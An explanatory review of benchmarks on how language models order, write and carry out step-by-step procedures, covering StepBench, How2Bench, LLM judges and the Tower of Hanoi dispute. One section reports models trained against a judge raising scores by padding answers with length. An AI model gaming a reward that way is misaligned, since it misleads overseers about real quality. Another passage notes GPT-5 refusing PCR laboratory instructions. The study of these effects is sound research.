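Larger models did better, but the gains varied by task. From Qwen3 4B to Qwen3 32B, accuracy rose by 37 points on the last step, 11 on ordering, 8 on the wrong step and only 2 on the missing step. Reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's score by 13 points on missing steps but by only 1 on ordering. Command A Reasoning was 7.5 points better than Command A at ordering and 15.2 points worse at recovering missing steps, but the two models were trained separately, so reasoning may not be the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol ran without reasoning,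 and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so 63.0% is not the limit of what current models can do.

Longer procedures were much harder to put back in order. GPT-5.6 Sol restored 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Its edit similarity fell much less, from 86.8 to 76.6. (The two scores are equal at two steps because the only possible mistake is to reverse the pair.) So its answers for long procedures were usually close to the reference, with a few steps out of place.

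Simple arithmetic can account for most of the fall in exact accuracy. On two-step procedures, the model matches the reference order with a probability of 0.868. If it did the same for each neighbouring pair in a longer procedure, and these decisions were independent, it would get all eight pairs in a nine-step procedure right with a probability of 0.868⁸, or about 0.32. The assumption is crude, but the result is very close to 33.1%. The drop could therefore come from a steady rate of small disagreements with the reference order or from the model losing track of long procedures.

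Length did not harm every skill. Gemini 3 Flash found the wrong step in 68.5% of four-step procedures and in 80.3% of those with nine or more, even though it had more steps to choose from. A longer procedure may provide more context that makes the wrong step stand out. The much smaller Qwen3 4B did worse on longer procedures, falling from 51.1% at three steps to 42.5% at seven or eight.

### What exact match counts as a mistake

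Suppose a procedure has five steps, A to E. A and B must come before C, and D and E must come after it, but the cook can do each pair in either order. Four orders work, but exact match counts only one as correct. A model that identified every dependency and picked a working order at random would score 25%, while a model that had only learned the order in which people usually write the steps would score 100%. Exact-order accuracy can therefore favour a model that has learned the usual order over one that can work out which orders are possible.

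It may also limit what reasoning can achieve. Reasoning can show that C needs both A and B, but not which of the two the author happened to list first. This could explain why Qwen3 32B gained only one point, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

Rahmani and colleagues report no human score for ordering. The best available comparison comes from *Understanding Multimodal Procedural Knowledge by Sequencing Multimodal Instructional Manuals* (Wu, Spangher and colleagues, 2021), in which crowd workers unscrambled 300 wikiHow procedures, using at most five steps from each. The researchers chose procedures that seemed to have a proper order. People working from the text alone restored the original order 66.9% of the time.

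The figure is not directly comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's 63.0% because the procedures are different. The crowd workers also had more information, since they could read up to five sentences per step, while steps in StepBench average about seven words. But 63.0% is clearly not evidence of a large gap between models and people.

Other workers in the same study looked for alternative orders and found them for 49 of the 300 procedures. Counting these orders as correct raised the human score on the 49 from 43.8% to 71.4%, and the overall score from 66.9% to 71.4%. Adding the articles' photographs helped more, raising the strict score to 79.6%. Many human errors therefore came from unclear text, and interchangeable steps explain only some of the errors. The count of alternatives may be too low because the workers started from the printed order and had to notice that another order would also work.

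Wu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to unscramble wikiHow articles. It restored 58.7% of the same 300 procedures from text, although it had not seen their narrower subject categories in training. A small model can evidently learn a lot about how wikiHow authors order their steps.

Models agree less with a reference order when it is less clearly meant as a sequence. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a language model ordered the steps of 345 business processes from a published catalogue. Its average tau was 0.53, far below the scores of around 0.9 on recipes. Agreement was higher where the catalogue's order was more clearly meant as a sequence.

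The StepBench references probably also contain errors from GPT-4.1's editing. Three people compared the original and edited versions of 200 procedures, checking whether GPT-4.1 had kept every necessary step, removed the unnecessary ones and left a logical order. A majority judged 81.5% of the edits correct. Only some of the faults in the other 18.5% will concern the order, but where they do, a model may lose the point for giving a better order than the reference. The editing might also favour models that share GPT-4.1's preferences, though nobody appears to have tested this. One weak sign of it is that GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, leads on ordering, while Gemini 3 Flash leads on the other three tasks.

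### Scoring only the dependencies

A partial-order score would ignore the free pairs and check only the dependent ones. This would reverse the ranking of the two cakes in the table above, because whipping the cream first respects all ten dependencies, while filling the cake before it cools respects nine. A tester could report the average share of dependencies respected and the share of procedures in which the model broke none. The second figure is the one that matters to the cook, since a single broken dependency can ruin the cake. The tester could also see which dependency the model broke, which exact match and edit similarity don't show.

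This kind of score needs a dependency graph for every procedure. People can supply these graphs fairly consistently. In *proScript* (2021), a collection of everyday scripts stored as partial orders, human annotators matched the recorded arrows with an F1 of about 0.89. *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (2024) uses a cheaper method. GPT-4 listed the dependencies of each shuffled procedure five times, and the researchers kept the procedure only if at least four of the lists agreed. However, the lists may share a mistake, and other models would then score better for making it too.

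In *MCPGen*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) already score order this way for software workflows, which are sequences of calls to programs that search, send messages or process data. They shuffled 100 workflows averaging nine tools each. For workflows that branch, which may have several valid orders, they measured the share of dependencies that a model's answer satisfied. For the rest, they used the longest series that the answer shared with the correct order. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.5% on order, and even GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, scored 79.8%.

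The large contrast with Gemini's 58.7% on StepBench has several causes. Yang and colleagues give partial credit, and their models can read what data each program needs and returns. The input therefore includes many of the dependencies explicitly, while requirements are rarely written out in wikiHow steps. If the graphs were consistent with the reference orders, a partial-order score on StepBench would be at least as high as the exact-match score, but how much higher is unknown.

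### The articles from 2026

To check for contamination, Rahmani and colleagues repeated the tests on their 214 procedures from articles created in 2026. They compared the results with those for older procedures from the same categories, adjusting for length. Averaged over the 14 configurations, accuracy on the newer procedures was lower by 1.4 points on the last step, 0.5 on the missing step, 0.6 on the wrong step and 8.3 on ordering.

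The abstract calls comprehension scores stable, which is true of three of the four tasks. The average also hides large differences between models. On ordering, Gemini 3 Flash lost 20.7 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 11.7, while Qwen3 4B lost 2.2 and Llama 3.1 8B almost nothing. With 214 procedures, chance could move a score near 60% by six or seven points either way, so it does not easily explain Gemini's loss. Llama's score was already too low to fall much, but Qwen3 4B started at 38.0% and had room to fall further.

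Memorisation is one possible explanation. Larger models generally memorise more of their training text, and a model that has memorised an article can reproduce its steps in the printed order, even where the order doesn't matter. But memorisation should also help with choosing the last step and the missing step, because the correct option comes from the same article, and those scores hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been trained on some of the new articles, since its training dates are unverified.

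Stable scores don't prove that a model hasn't seen the test data, either. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) based two kinds of question on the same mathematics and physics papers. When the questions were multi-step problems that a language model composed from the papers' theorems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher for papers that appeared after their training data ended. When the questions were abstracts with words blanked out, most scores were lower for the newer papers, by 5.3 points for Llama 3.1 405B. Questions that stay close to the original text are therefore more likely to expose memorisation. All four StepBench tasks stay fairly close to the articles, but only the ordering task requires a model to reproduce the whole sequence.

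Rahmani and colleagues prepared the new procedures with a variant of the original method, and the goals are shorter, averaging 7.1 words compared with 10.6 in the old set. Their steps may also be easier to reorder, or the tasks may be less familiar, so that a model can identify the steps that belong but not put them in their usual order. Dependency graphs for both sets could help separate these explanations. If the extra errors on the new articles break dependencies, the models are worse at working out what the newer procedures require; otherwise, they are only failing to reproduce the order the articles' writers chose.

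## Writing instructions that reach a stated goal: How2Bench

Chang and colleagues built How2Bench to measure how often a model can write instructions for a stated goal, such as selling an apartment, without a serious error. The model must supply the steps itself, whereas in the ordering task it receives them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, succeeded for 68% of 7,000 goals. Rahmani and colleagues applied the same standard to the StepBench procedures, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.1%. Both figures depend on an LLM judge, which makes enough mistakes to affect them.

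### One question instead of word overlap

Older tests counted the words that a model's procedure shared with a reference. This count doesn't distinguish serious omissions from minor ones, as the cake recipe without its cooling step illustrated, and Rahmani and colleagues give real examples. To turn all-purpose flour into cake flour, the reference replaces two tablespoons from a cup of flour with cornstarch and sifts the mixture five times. Llama 3.1 8B included the repeated sifting but left out the cornstarch, so the result is still all-purpose flour. In another example, the reference checks how long a Linux computer has been running with the command "uptime -p", and the model wrote "uptime", which gives the same information in a different format. Both omissions lower the score, though only the missing cornstarch makes the procedure fail.

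Chang and colleagues instead mark a procedure as failed if it contains even one critical failure. The judge receives the goal, the reference and the model's procedure, and lists every critical failure. Missing essential steps, contradictions and severe vagueness count, but a change of order that doesn't affect the result does not.

One example is the sale of a share in a jointly owned apartment. In the reference instructions, the seller draws up a notice with a notary, sends it to the co-owners, waits 30 days in case one of them wants to buy, and then sells to an outsider. Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions included having the notary draft the notice, sending it and keeping the receipt, but then went straight to the sale agreement. The judge failed them for leaving out the wait. The instructions from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 passed, although neither answer specified the length of the wait.

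The models also received a list of the things used in the reference, in this case a notary, a notarial document, a letter and a receipt. Gemini's procedure uses all four. Waiting requires no object, so the list contained no clue to that step. To include it, a model has to know the legal rule or work out that a notice is pointless if the co-owners have no time to respond.

### From web pages to test items

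Chang and colleagues began with 980,000 web pages. A language model extracted a goal and a list of steps from each page that contained a procedure. Simple rules then removed lists that were repetitive or had fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps. Next, a language model discarded procedures about particular products or computer interfaces, calculations, creative tasks, tips in no fixed order, and procedures that could not work. This left 351,162 procedures on 14 topics, including food, law and industry. The test uses 500 from each topic.

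A goal such as "make a stew" can be reached in too many ways for one reference answer to be much help in grading. A model therefore rewrote the goals so that the listed steps were nearly the only way to reach them. One rewritten goal is to make a particular Bolivian pork stew, thickened and served with potatoes and white corn. The model being tested is also told exactly how many steps to write, and each must be one short sentence.

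These restrictions make answers easier to compare, but they also give away part of the plan. For example, the apartment goal mentions "notifying co-owners". A high score therefore shows that a model can fill in a partly specified procedure, not that it can choose every step from the goal alone.

The judge must also assume that the reference works and use as little outside knowledge as possible. This is a problem when the reference is odd, such as one that explains how to interpret an astrological birth chart. It can also lead the judge to fail a procedure over a harmless difference. The judge's instructions include a recipe that soaks red lentils for 30 minutes instead of the reference's eight hours, and they label this a critical failure. But red lentils don't need soaking, and the recipe simmers them until they are soft. Passing therefore means roughly that the procedure keeps everything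 essential in the reference, not necessarily that it works.

### How well the judge agrees with people

In early trials, many annotators either treated every difference from the reference as critical or missed clear errors because the text read smoothly. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. After better training and a qualifying test, three selected annotators reached 0.59.

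Using GPT-5 to judge the 7,000 items costs about $15 per run, so Chang and colleagues trained a smaller judge, the 8-billion-parameter How2Judge, on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. How2Judge agreed with the majority of the three annotators on 80.5% of 200 procedures. None of the 200 required specialist knowledge, so the figure doesn't measure how well the judge handles property law or laboratory work.

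There is reason to doubt the scores for laboratory instructions. One item concerns PCR, a method of copying DNA by heating and cooling a sample in a machine, and the reference answer gives the temperatures and times. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only that the user should run an "optimized" program, and the judge failed it for vagueness. Claude Opus 4.5 passed with "appropriate cycling conditions", which is just as vague. GPT-5 refused to give laboratory instructions, which also counted as a failure, so the score partly reflects what a model is willing to write.

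### Weak and strong models

| Model | Valid-plan rate on How2Bench (%) |
|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 6.0 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 27.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 30.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 |

Newer models have since replaced the three at the bottom of the table, so 68% is not the current limit.

How2Judge learned from GPT-5, which ranked first, so it might favour GPT-5's answers. Chang and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 mark the same answers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. The ranking stayed the same, but the scores changed with the judge, so a valid-plan rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it. In a separate set of answers, a version of Qwen3 8B that reasons before answering scored 38.5% with How2Judge, 32.6% with GPT-5 and 20.1% with Gemini.

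Procedures with more steps fail more often. For GPT-5, each additional step lowered the odds of passing by about 15%, with topic, materials and relative length held constant. At that rate, five more steps would reduce a 75% chance of passing to about 57%.

Published versions of the Olmo models, saved during training, show that a model can learn the form of a procedure long before it can reliably supply the content. About 5% of the way through its main training, the 32B Olmo 2 model wrote the wrong number of steps in only 3.7% of cases, but only 6% of its procedures passed. By the end of that stage, the share with the wrong number of steps had barely changed, at 3.3%, while 15% of the procedures passed. A further stage of training raised the pass rate to 32%.

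### Training a model to satisfy the judge

If How2Judge can identify good procedures, its verdicts can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Chang and colleagues trained three models this way on goals from other procedures. An attempt earned a reward if How2Judge found no critical failure, and further rewards for a correctly numbered list and for a length close to the reference's.

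| Model | Before | After | Gain with How2Judge | Gain with GPT-5 as judge | Gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 | 43.5 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 | 48.6 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3 | 37.9 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

All three gained more than 10 points, and their average scores on 12 unrelated benchmarks did not fall. But a model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to get higher scores from that judge without writing better instructions.

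Chang and colleagues noticed that rewording a procedure at greater length could raise its score, even when they tried to add no information. When they trained Qwen3 8B without the reward for normal length, its answers grew to 1.53 times the length of the references and its score rose to 67.0%, almost level with GPT-5. With the length reward, it reached only 48.6%, so nearly two thirds of the apparent gain from training depended on longer answers. Some of the extra text may have been useful, such as a temperature or a quantity added to a step, but the judge's score doesn't show how much was useful detail and how much was padding.

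The models also improved when scored by other judges, so it is unlikely that they only exploited a quirk of How2Judge. GPT-5 is a weak check because How2Judge was trained to imitate it. Gemini is a better check, and between 64% and 80% of each gain remained under its scoring. However, Gemini used the same definition of a critical failure and the same references, and judges that share a rubric can make the same errors.

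Chang and colleagues also tested whether the models had only learned the expected format. They applied the same reinforcement learning to versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in training. Scores rose by 3.6 points for a version that had completed 10% of its main training and by 20.3 points for the finished one. Learning the format alone should have helped both versions about equally, so the gains seem to depend on knowledge the model already has.

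A second check, of whether the gains carry over to topics outside the training data, is less reassuring. Gains from learning a format should carry over, because a format works for any topic. Qwen3 8B gained 9.4 points overall when it trained only on science and technology procedures, nearly as much as with all 14 topics. It gained 14.9 points on crime and law but only 8.4 on science and technology. Training only on food gave a smaller overall gain of 5.6 points. Much of what the model learned from the science and technology procedures was evidently general. It may have learned a useful habit, such as stating quantities, or one that raises the judge's scores without improving the instructions.

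Training the models to imitate the reference procedures worked less well, lowering Qwen3 8B's score from 35.3% to 32.5% and Olmo 3 7B's from 30.2% to 22.1%. This fits the argument against word overlap, since a model can move closer to the references' wording without making fewer critical errors. But the models trained this way also wrote shorter answers, about a quarter shorter in Olmo's case, and shorter answers tend to score lower.

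The deliberate contamination described in the first section supports the same conclusion. Olmo 3 7B gained 3.3 points after training on a source document once, but only 2.5 points after training on it ten times. The first exposure may have taught it a few relevant facts, but memorising the wording produced no measurable further gain.

### The same standard on StepBench

Rahmani and colleagues adopted the critical-failure question and trained their own 8B judge on 82,000 GPT-5 verdicts. To write a full plan, their models receive only the task's title, without a list of materials or a number of steps, so they have to choose more for themselves than on How2Bench. The prompt also doesn't limit the answer's length, which may help models that write long answers.

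| Model | Next step (%) | Full plan (%) | Change in full plan on 2026 procedures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.7 | 92.1 | −15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0 | 84.5 | −13.8 |
| Command A Reasoning | 70.0 | 82.0 | −16.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.7 | 73.8 | −21.7 |
| Command A | 70.7 | 67.4 | −13.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.5 | 66.2 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 53.6 | −22.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.1 | 11.2 | −2.0 |

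Surprisingly, the best models do worse at writing one step than at writing all of them. The scoring probably explains part of this. A program replaces the original step in the reference with the new one and leaves everything else unchanged. The judge then evaluates the complete procedure, not the new step alone.

A model given the first three steps of the sponge cake recipe, up to baking, might propose whipping the cream. This is a good next step, but the program substitutes it for the cooling step, so the resulting recipe includes whipping the cream twice and omits cooling the cake. The judge should fail it. On the next-step score, as on exact-order accuracy, a model can therefore lose the point for choosing a different order that the goal allows.

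Qwen3 4B's 11.2% on full plans also looks oddly low beside its 64.1% on next steps. Answers that a program cannot read count as failures, so formatting errors may explain the gap. A later version of the same model scored 57.3%.

### A score that the judge's error rates rule out

The StepBench judge agreed with the majority of three annotators on 82.5% of 200 plans. It passed 84.8% of the plans that people called valid and failed 80.2% of those they called faulty, which means that it wrongly passed 19.8% of the faulty ones. If these rates held for every model, and v were the true share of valid plans, the reported score would be

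reported score = 0.848 × v + 0.198 × (1 − v).

A model whose plans were all valid would score 84.8%, and one whose plans were all faulty would score 19.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%, above this range, and Qwen3 4B scored 11.2%, below it.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct a raw score with error rates estimated from human labels. Here, that means solving the equation for v, which gives v = (reported score − 0.198) / 0.650. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result is 111% valid plans.

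The small sample is part of the problem. The percentages correspond to 84 of 99 valid plans and 81 of 101 faulty ones, so the true pass rate for valid plans could plausibly be between about 77% and 91%. Even at 91%, a model that wrote only valid plans would score slightly below 92.1%. It is more likely that the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the plan. A strong model may write valid plans that are easy to recognise, and a weak one may make obvious mistakes.

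How2Judge evidently rarely passes very bad instructions. On its own sample of 200, it passed about 20% of the procedures that people called faulty. If that rate held for every model, none would score much below 20%, but Olmo 2 1B scored 6.0%, and versions saved early in its training scored below 1%.

Comparisons between models can be misleading if the judge's error rates differ from one model to another. If two models each write 70% valid plans and the judge passes 20% of the faulty plans from both, but passes 85% of one model's valid plans and 92% of the other's, the models will score 65.5% and 70.4% although they are equally good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting both scores with the same error rates can even reverse a comparison while making the wrong result look certain. The 25-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Command A is probably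 too large to be caused by such differences in judging, but the 1.2-point gap between Command A and Qwen3 14B could easily be.

### What a correlation of 0.96 leaves open

Full plans are expensive to grade, so Rahmani and colleagues checked whether the cheaper tasks could replace them. They ranked the 14 configurations on each task and compared each ranking with the ranking by full-plan validity. The rank correlation was 0.96 for restoring the order, 0.95 for choosing the last step, 0.93 for finding the wrong step, 0.89 for writing the next step and 0.85 for recovering a missing step. All five correlations stayed above 0.80 when the researchers kept only one configuration per model or left out GPT-5.6 Sol.

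Larger and better-trained models tend to be better at almost everything, which is enough to produce a high correlation, so the 0.96 doesn't show that models write good plans because they understand the order of steps. Suppose three models succeed at both tasks 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and that whether a model succeeds at one task on a given procedure is unrelated to whether it succeeds at the other. The correlation across the models is perfect. Yet when the best model has put a procedure in the right order, its chance of writing a valid plan for the same goal is still 80%. Rahmani and colleagues warn that the correlations hold for models and not for individual procedures.

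The results by category suggest how much ordering and planning scores can differ. On average, the models restored the order of 64% of the procedures for making putty, dough and slime, the highest share among the 20 largest categories, but only 47% of their full plans for these tasks passed. In finance and business, they restored 49% of the orders and 76% of their plans passed. Across the 20 categories, the rank correlation between the two averages is only about 0.1, so a good ordering score is a poor guide to which tasks a model can plan. This doesn't show that ordering and planning are unrelated, because procedures in different categories also differ in length and in how freely their steps can be rearranged.

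### The drop on procedures from 2026

On the 214 newer procedures, full-plan validity fell by an average of 16.2 points and next-step validity by 7.5, after adjustment for category and length. Both measures fell for every configuration, and full-plan validity fell about twice as much as ordering accuracy.

Memorisation of the articles is a less convincing explanation here than it was for ordering, where the strongest models lost the most and Llama 3.1 8B lost almost nothing. On full plans, Llama lost 22.1 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 15.7, even though larger models generally memorise more. The small gains in Chang and colleagues' contamination test are also evidence against memorisation, though that test used other models and another set of procedures.

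The newer goals are shorter, and a short goal may allow several methods when the reference describes only one. Rahmani and colleagues tested this by matching the two sets on goal length instead of procedure length, and the average drop grew to 19.7 points. The test is weak because short goals are scarce among the older procedures. Only 73 of those goals are at most six words long, while the much smaller newer set contains 99 that short. People checked the judge only on plans for older procedures, so its error rates on the newer ones are unknown.

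The tasks in new articles may be less familiar, since wikiHow had covered most common tasks long before 2026. A model that depends on well-known scripts would do worse on unfamiliar tasks, but so would a capable planner that lacked the necessary facts.

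## Carrying out a procedure that is given in full

A model may write a faulty procedure because it lacks a fact. A tester can rule this out by supplying the whole procedure and asking the model only to carry it out. Models still fail, and they fail more often as the procedure gets longer. Researchers disagree about what these failures mean.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known disagreement began in June 2025 and concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

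Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked reasoning models for the complete list of moves to solve the Tower of Hanoi and checked every move with a program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy dropped to zero with a few more.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt. It is short: to move a stack, move everything except the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and move the rest on top of it. The smaller stacks are moved the same way. Accuracy did not improve, and the models began to fail at about the same number of disks as before. This surprised the researchers, because following a method should take much less work than finding one.

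The Tower of Hanoi method is famous, so the models had probably already learned it in training and supplying it gave them nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. Supplying the method made no difference there either, so lacking the method was probably not the main problem. But following the Hanoi method is harder than following a list of steps, because the model has to expand the method into 255 moves and keep track of which smaller stack it is working on.

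Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. One objection was that the answers were too long. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. The models failed with well under that number, but Lawsen argued that they sometimes stopped early, and quoted one that wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials.

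The other objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for not solving these cases.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which requires only 11 crossings. They also replied to the point about length that, with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 of 255, which is an error rather than an unfinished list. Lawsen's program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model can state the method but not that it can carry it out.

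Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. For the Tower of Hanoi, they requested only a few moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onward, often moving disks back and forth within the rules but getting no closer to the solution.

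In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take almost 200 crossings. The solution is repetitive, since one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The hardest puzzle had only five pairs and a boat for three.

Impossible puzzles therefore explain some of the original River Crossing failures, but output limits do not explain the failures with eight disks. The disputed failures show less about how well models follow instructions than they seem to, because a model that makes a wrong move may have lost its place, misapplied the method or never used it.

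### Every step written out

Panda and colleagues' arithmetic procedures avoid most of these complications by spelling out every step. Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. Here is one of the five-step procedures, with the inputs S1 = 8 and S2 = 7:

| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 8 + 7 = 15 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 15 − 7 = 8 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 − S2 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
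| 4 | S6 = S4 − S2 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 + S5 | 7 + 1 = 8 |

The correct answer is 8. Mistral 7B, a small model, first answered 12, then listed every value correctly, including S7 = 8, and gave 12 again. As with the recipe explanations in CaT-Bench, the correct reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

A correct answer does not prove that the model carried out the steps. No later step uses the result of step 4, so a model could skip it and still answer correctly. The procedure also always returns its first input, because S7 equals S2 + (S1 − S2). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 8 without writing any steps, so its output does not show whether it calculated them or noticed this shortcut.

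Panda and colleagues tested 15 models on 55,000 procedures of 5 to 95 steps. On average, a model's first answer was right for 63% of the five-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones.

Part of this decline is due to large numbers. Repeated multiplication produced results as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and accuracy was about 35 points lower for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction. But even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% for procedures of 5 or 15 steps to 33.6% for those of 85 or 95. Length therefore lowers accuracy even without large numbers, though by less than the main result suggests.

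Panda and colleagues also varied the look-back, or how far back a step's inputs may come from. They report that accuracy fell by 23.85 points on average when the look-back increased from one step to seven. Their detailed figures show a smaller effect. Among the ten models that usually wrote out their steps, accuracy on procedures with mixed operations fell from 32.4% to 22.1%, a loss of 10.3 points or about a third of the original score. The 23.85-point figure may therefore be an average of relative declines.

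For the same ten models, a program checked the intermediate values. It counted a step as correct if the model had applied the right operation to its own earlier values, so one mistake did not make every later step wrong. The share of steps before the first mistake, called the correct prefix, fell from 89% in five-step procedures to 28% in 95-step procedures. The number of steps before the first mistake rose from four or five to about 27. Even a model with a constant error rate would complete a smaller share of a longer procedure before its first mistake.

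The check was also strict about rounding. Mistral's Magistral Small had an average correct prefix of 51.7% across all procedure lengths when values had to be within 0.1%, and 85.1% when they could be off by 1%. Arithmetic slips were the most common first mistake. The share of first mistakes that involved using the wrong values, swapping values or skipping a step rose from 22.5% in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest.

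Outputs with no readable answer made up 28.8% of the failures at five steps and 43.1% at 95. If these shares hold for all 15 models, about 11% of all outputs lacked a readable answer at five steps and 34% at 95, and accuracy among the remaining outputs fell from about 71% to 31%. The prompt may have contributed, because it included instructions both to show all the steps and to output only the answer.

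Models also left out more steps as procedures grew longer. Qwen3 4B wrote the full number of steps 54 percentage points less often at 95 steps than at five. Even among outputs with the right number of steps, only 36.9% had every value right.

In these tests, the models worked without tools and had one run per procedure. Panda and colleagues did not test any of the leading closed models, so the 20% does not establish a limit on what the best models can do. One model they did test, DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged 96.8% across all lengths on two of the easier sets of procedures.

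### Why there is no single error rate

Accuracy falls much less over long procedures than it would if errors simply compounded. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. An accuracy of 63% over five steps then implies that p is 0.63^(1/5), or about 91.2%. Over 95 steps, the same model would succeed 0.912⁹⁵ of the time, or about 0.02%. The observed accuracy is 20%, roughly a thousand times higher.

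This doesn't mean that mistakes fail to compound. The 63% is an average over very different models, whose overall accuracy ranged from 1.5% to 60%. Suppose there were just two models, one that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 79% right:

| Accuracy per step | Success over 5 steps | Success over 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 38% |
| 79% | 31% | Almost 0% |
| Average of the two | 63% | 19% |

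The averages almost match the real ones, although each model follows the formula exactly. Nearly all the successes on long procedures come from the stronger model, so the average falls much more slowly than a single error rate would predict. Differences between procedures have the same effect, because a model may be reliable at addition and poor at division. Some answers are also right despite a mistake in an earlier step. This happened in 12% to 20% of the examples for seven of the ten models whose steps Panda and colleagues checked.

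An average over models is therefore not enough to estimate how often any one model makes a mistake. That estimate requires the model's own results on steps of similar difficulty, and an error rate that stays constant throughout the task.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list.

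If the error rate were constant, the number of steps that a model can complete with a success rate of s would be

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. A model that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

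The error rate rose over successive turns. Qwen3 32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake was below 50%. If the error rate had been constant, accuracy would have to be about 95.5% per turn to produce that result, well below the model's accuracy on the first turn.

Models may do worse later in a conversation because of its growing length or because they make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with either correct totals or a chosen share of wrong ones. They then scored the answer at turn 100, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Carrying a wrong total forward therefore could not by itself lower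 the score.

With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100, but they did worse the more wrong answers the history contained. Larger models did better in long conversations but were no less affected by earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, so a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

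Reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models tested. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, which may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models that do not reason, deleting the earlier turns also helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in one turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it would have made about one mistake in every 10,000 steps. However, numbers can be added in any order, so this part of the test does not require a model to follow a fixed sequence, unlike Panda and colleagues' procedures,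 where each step may need the result of the one before.

*LEAD* (2026) addresses the same problem using the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. One method it compares gives the model only the current position and asks for one move and the resulting position. The model cannot see its earlier mistakes, so they cannot influence it the way Sinha and colleagues describe. But if it writes down a wrong position, the next step starts from that position.

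### Manuals of several thousand pages

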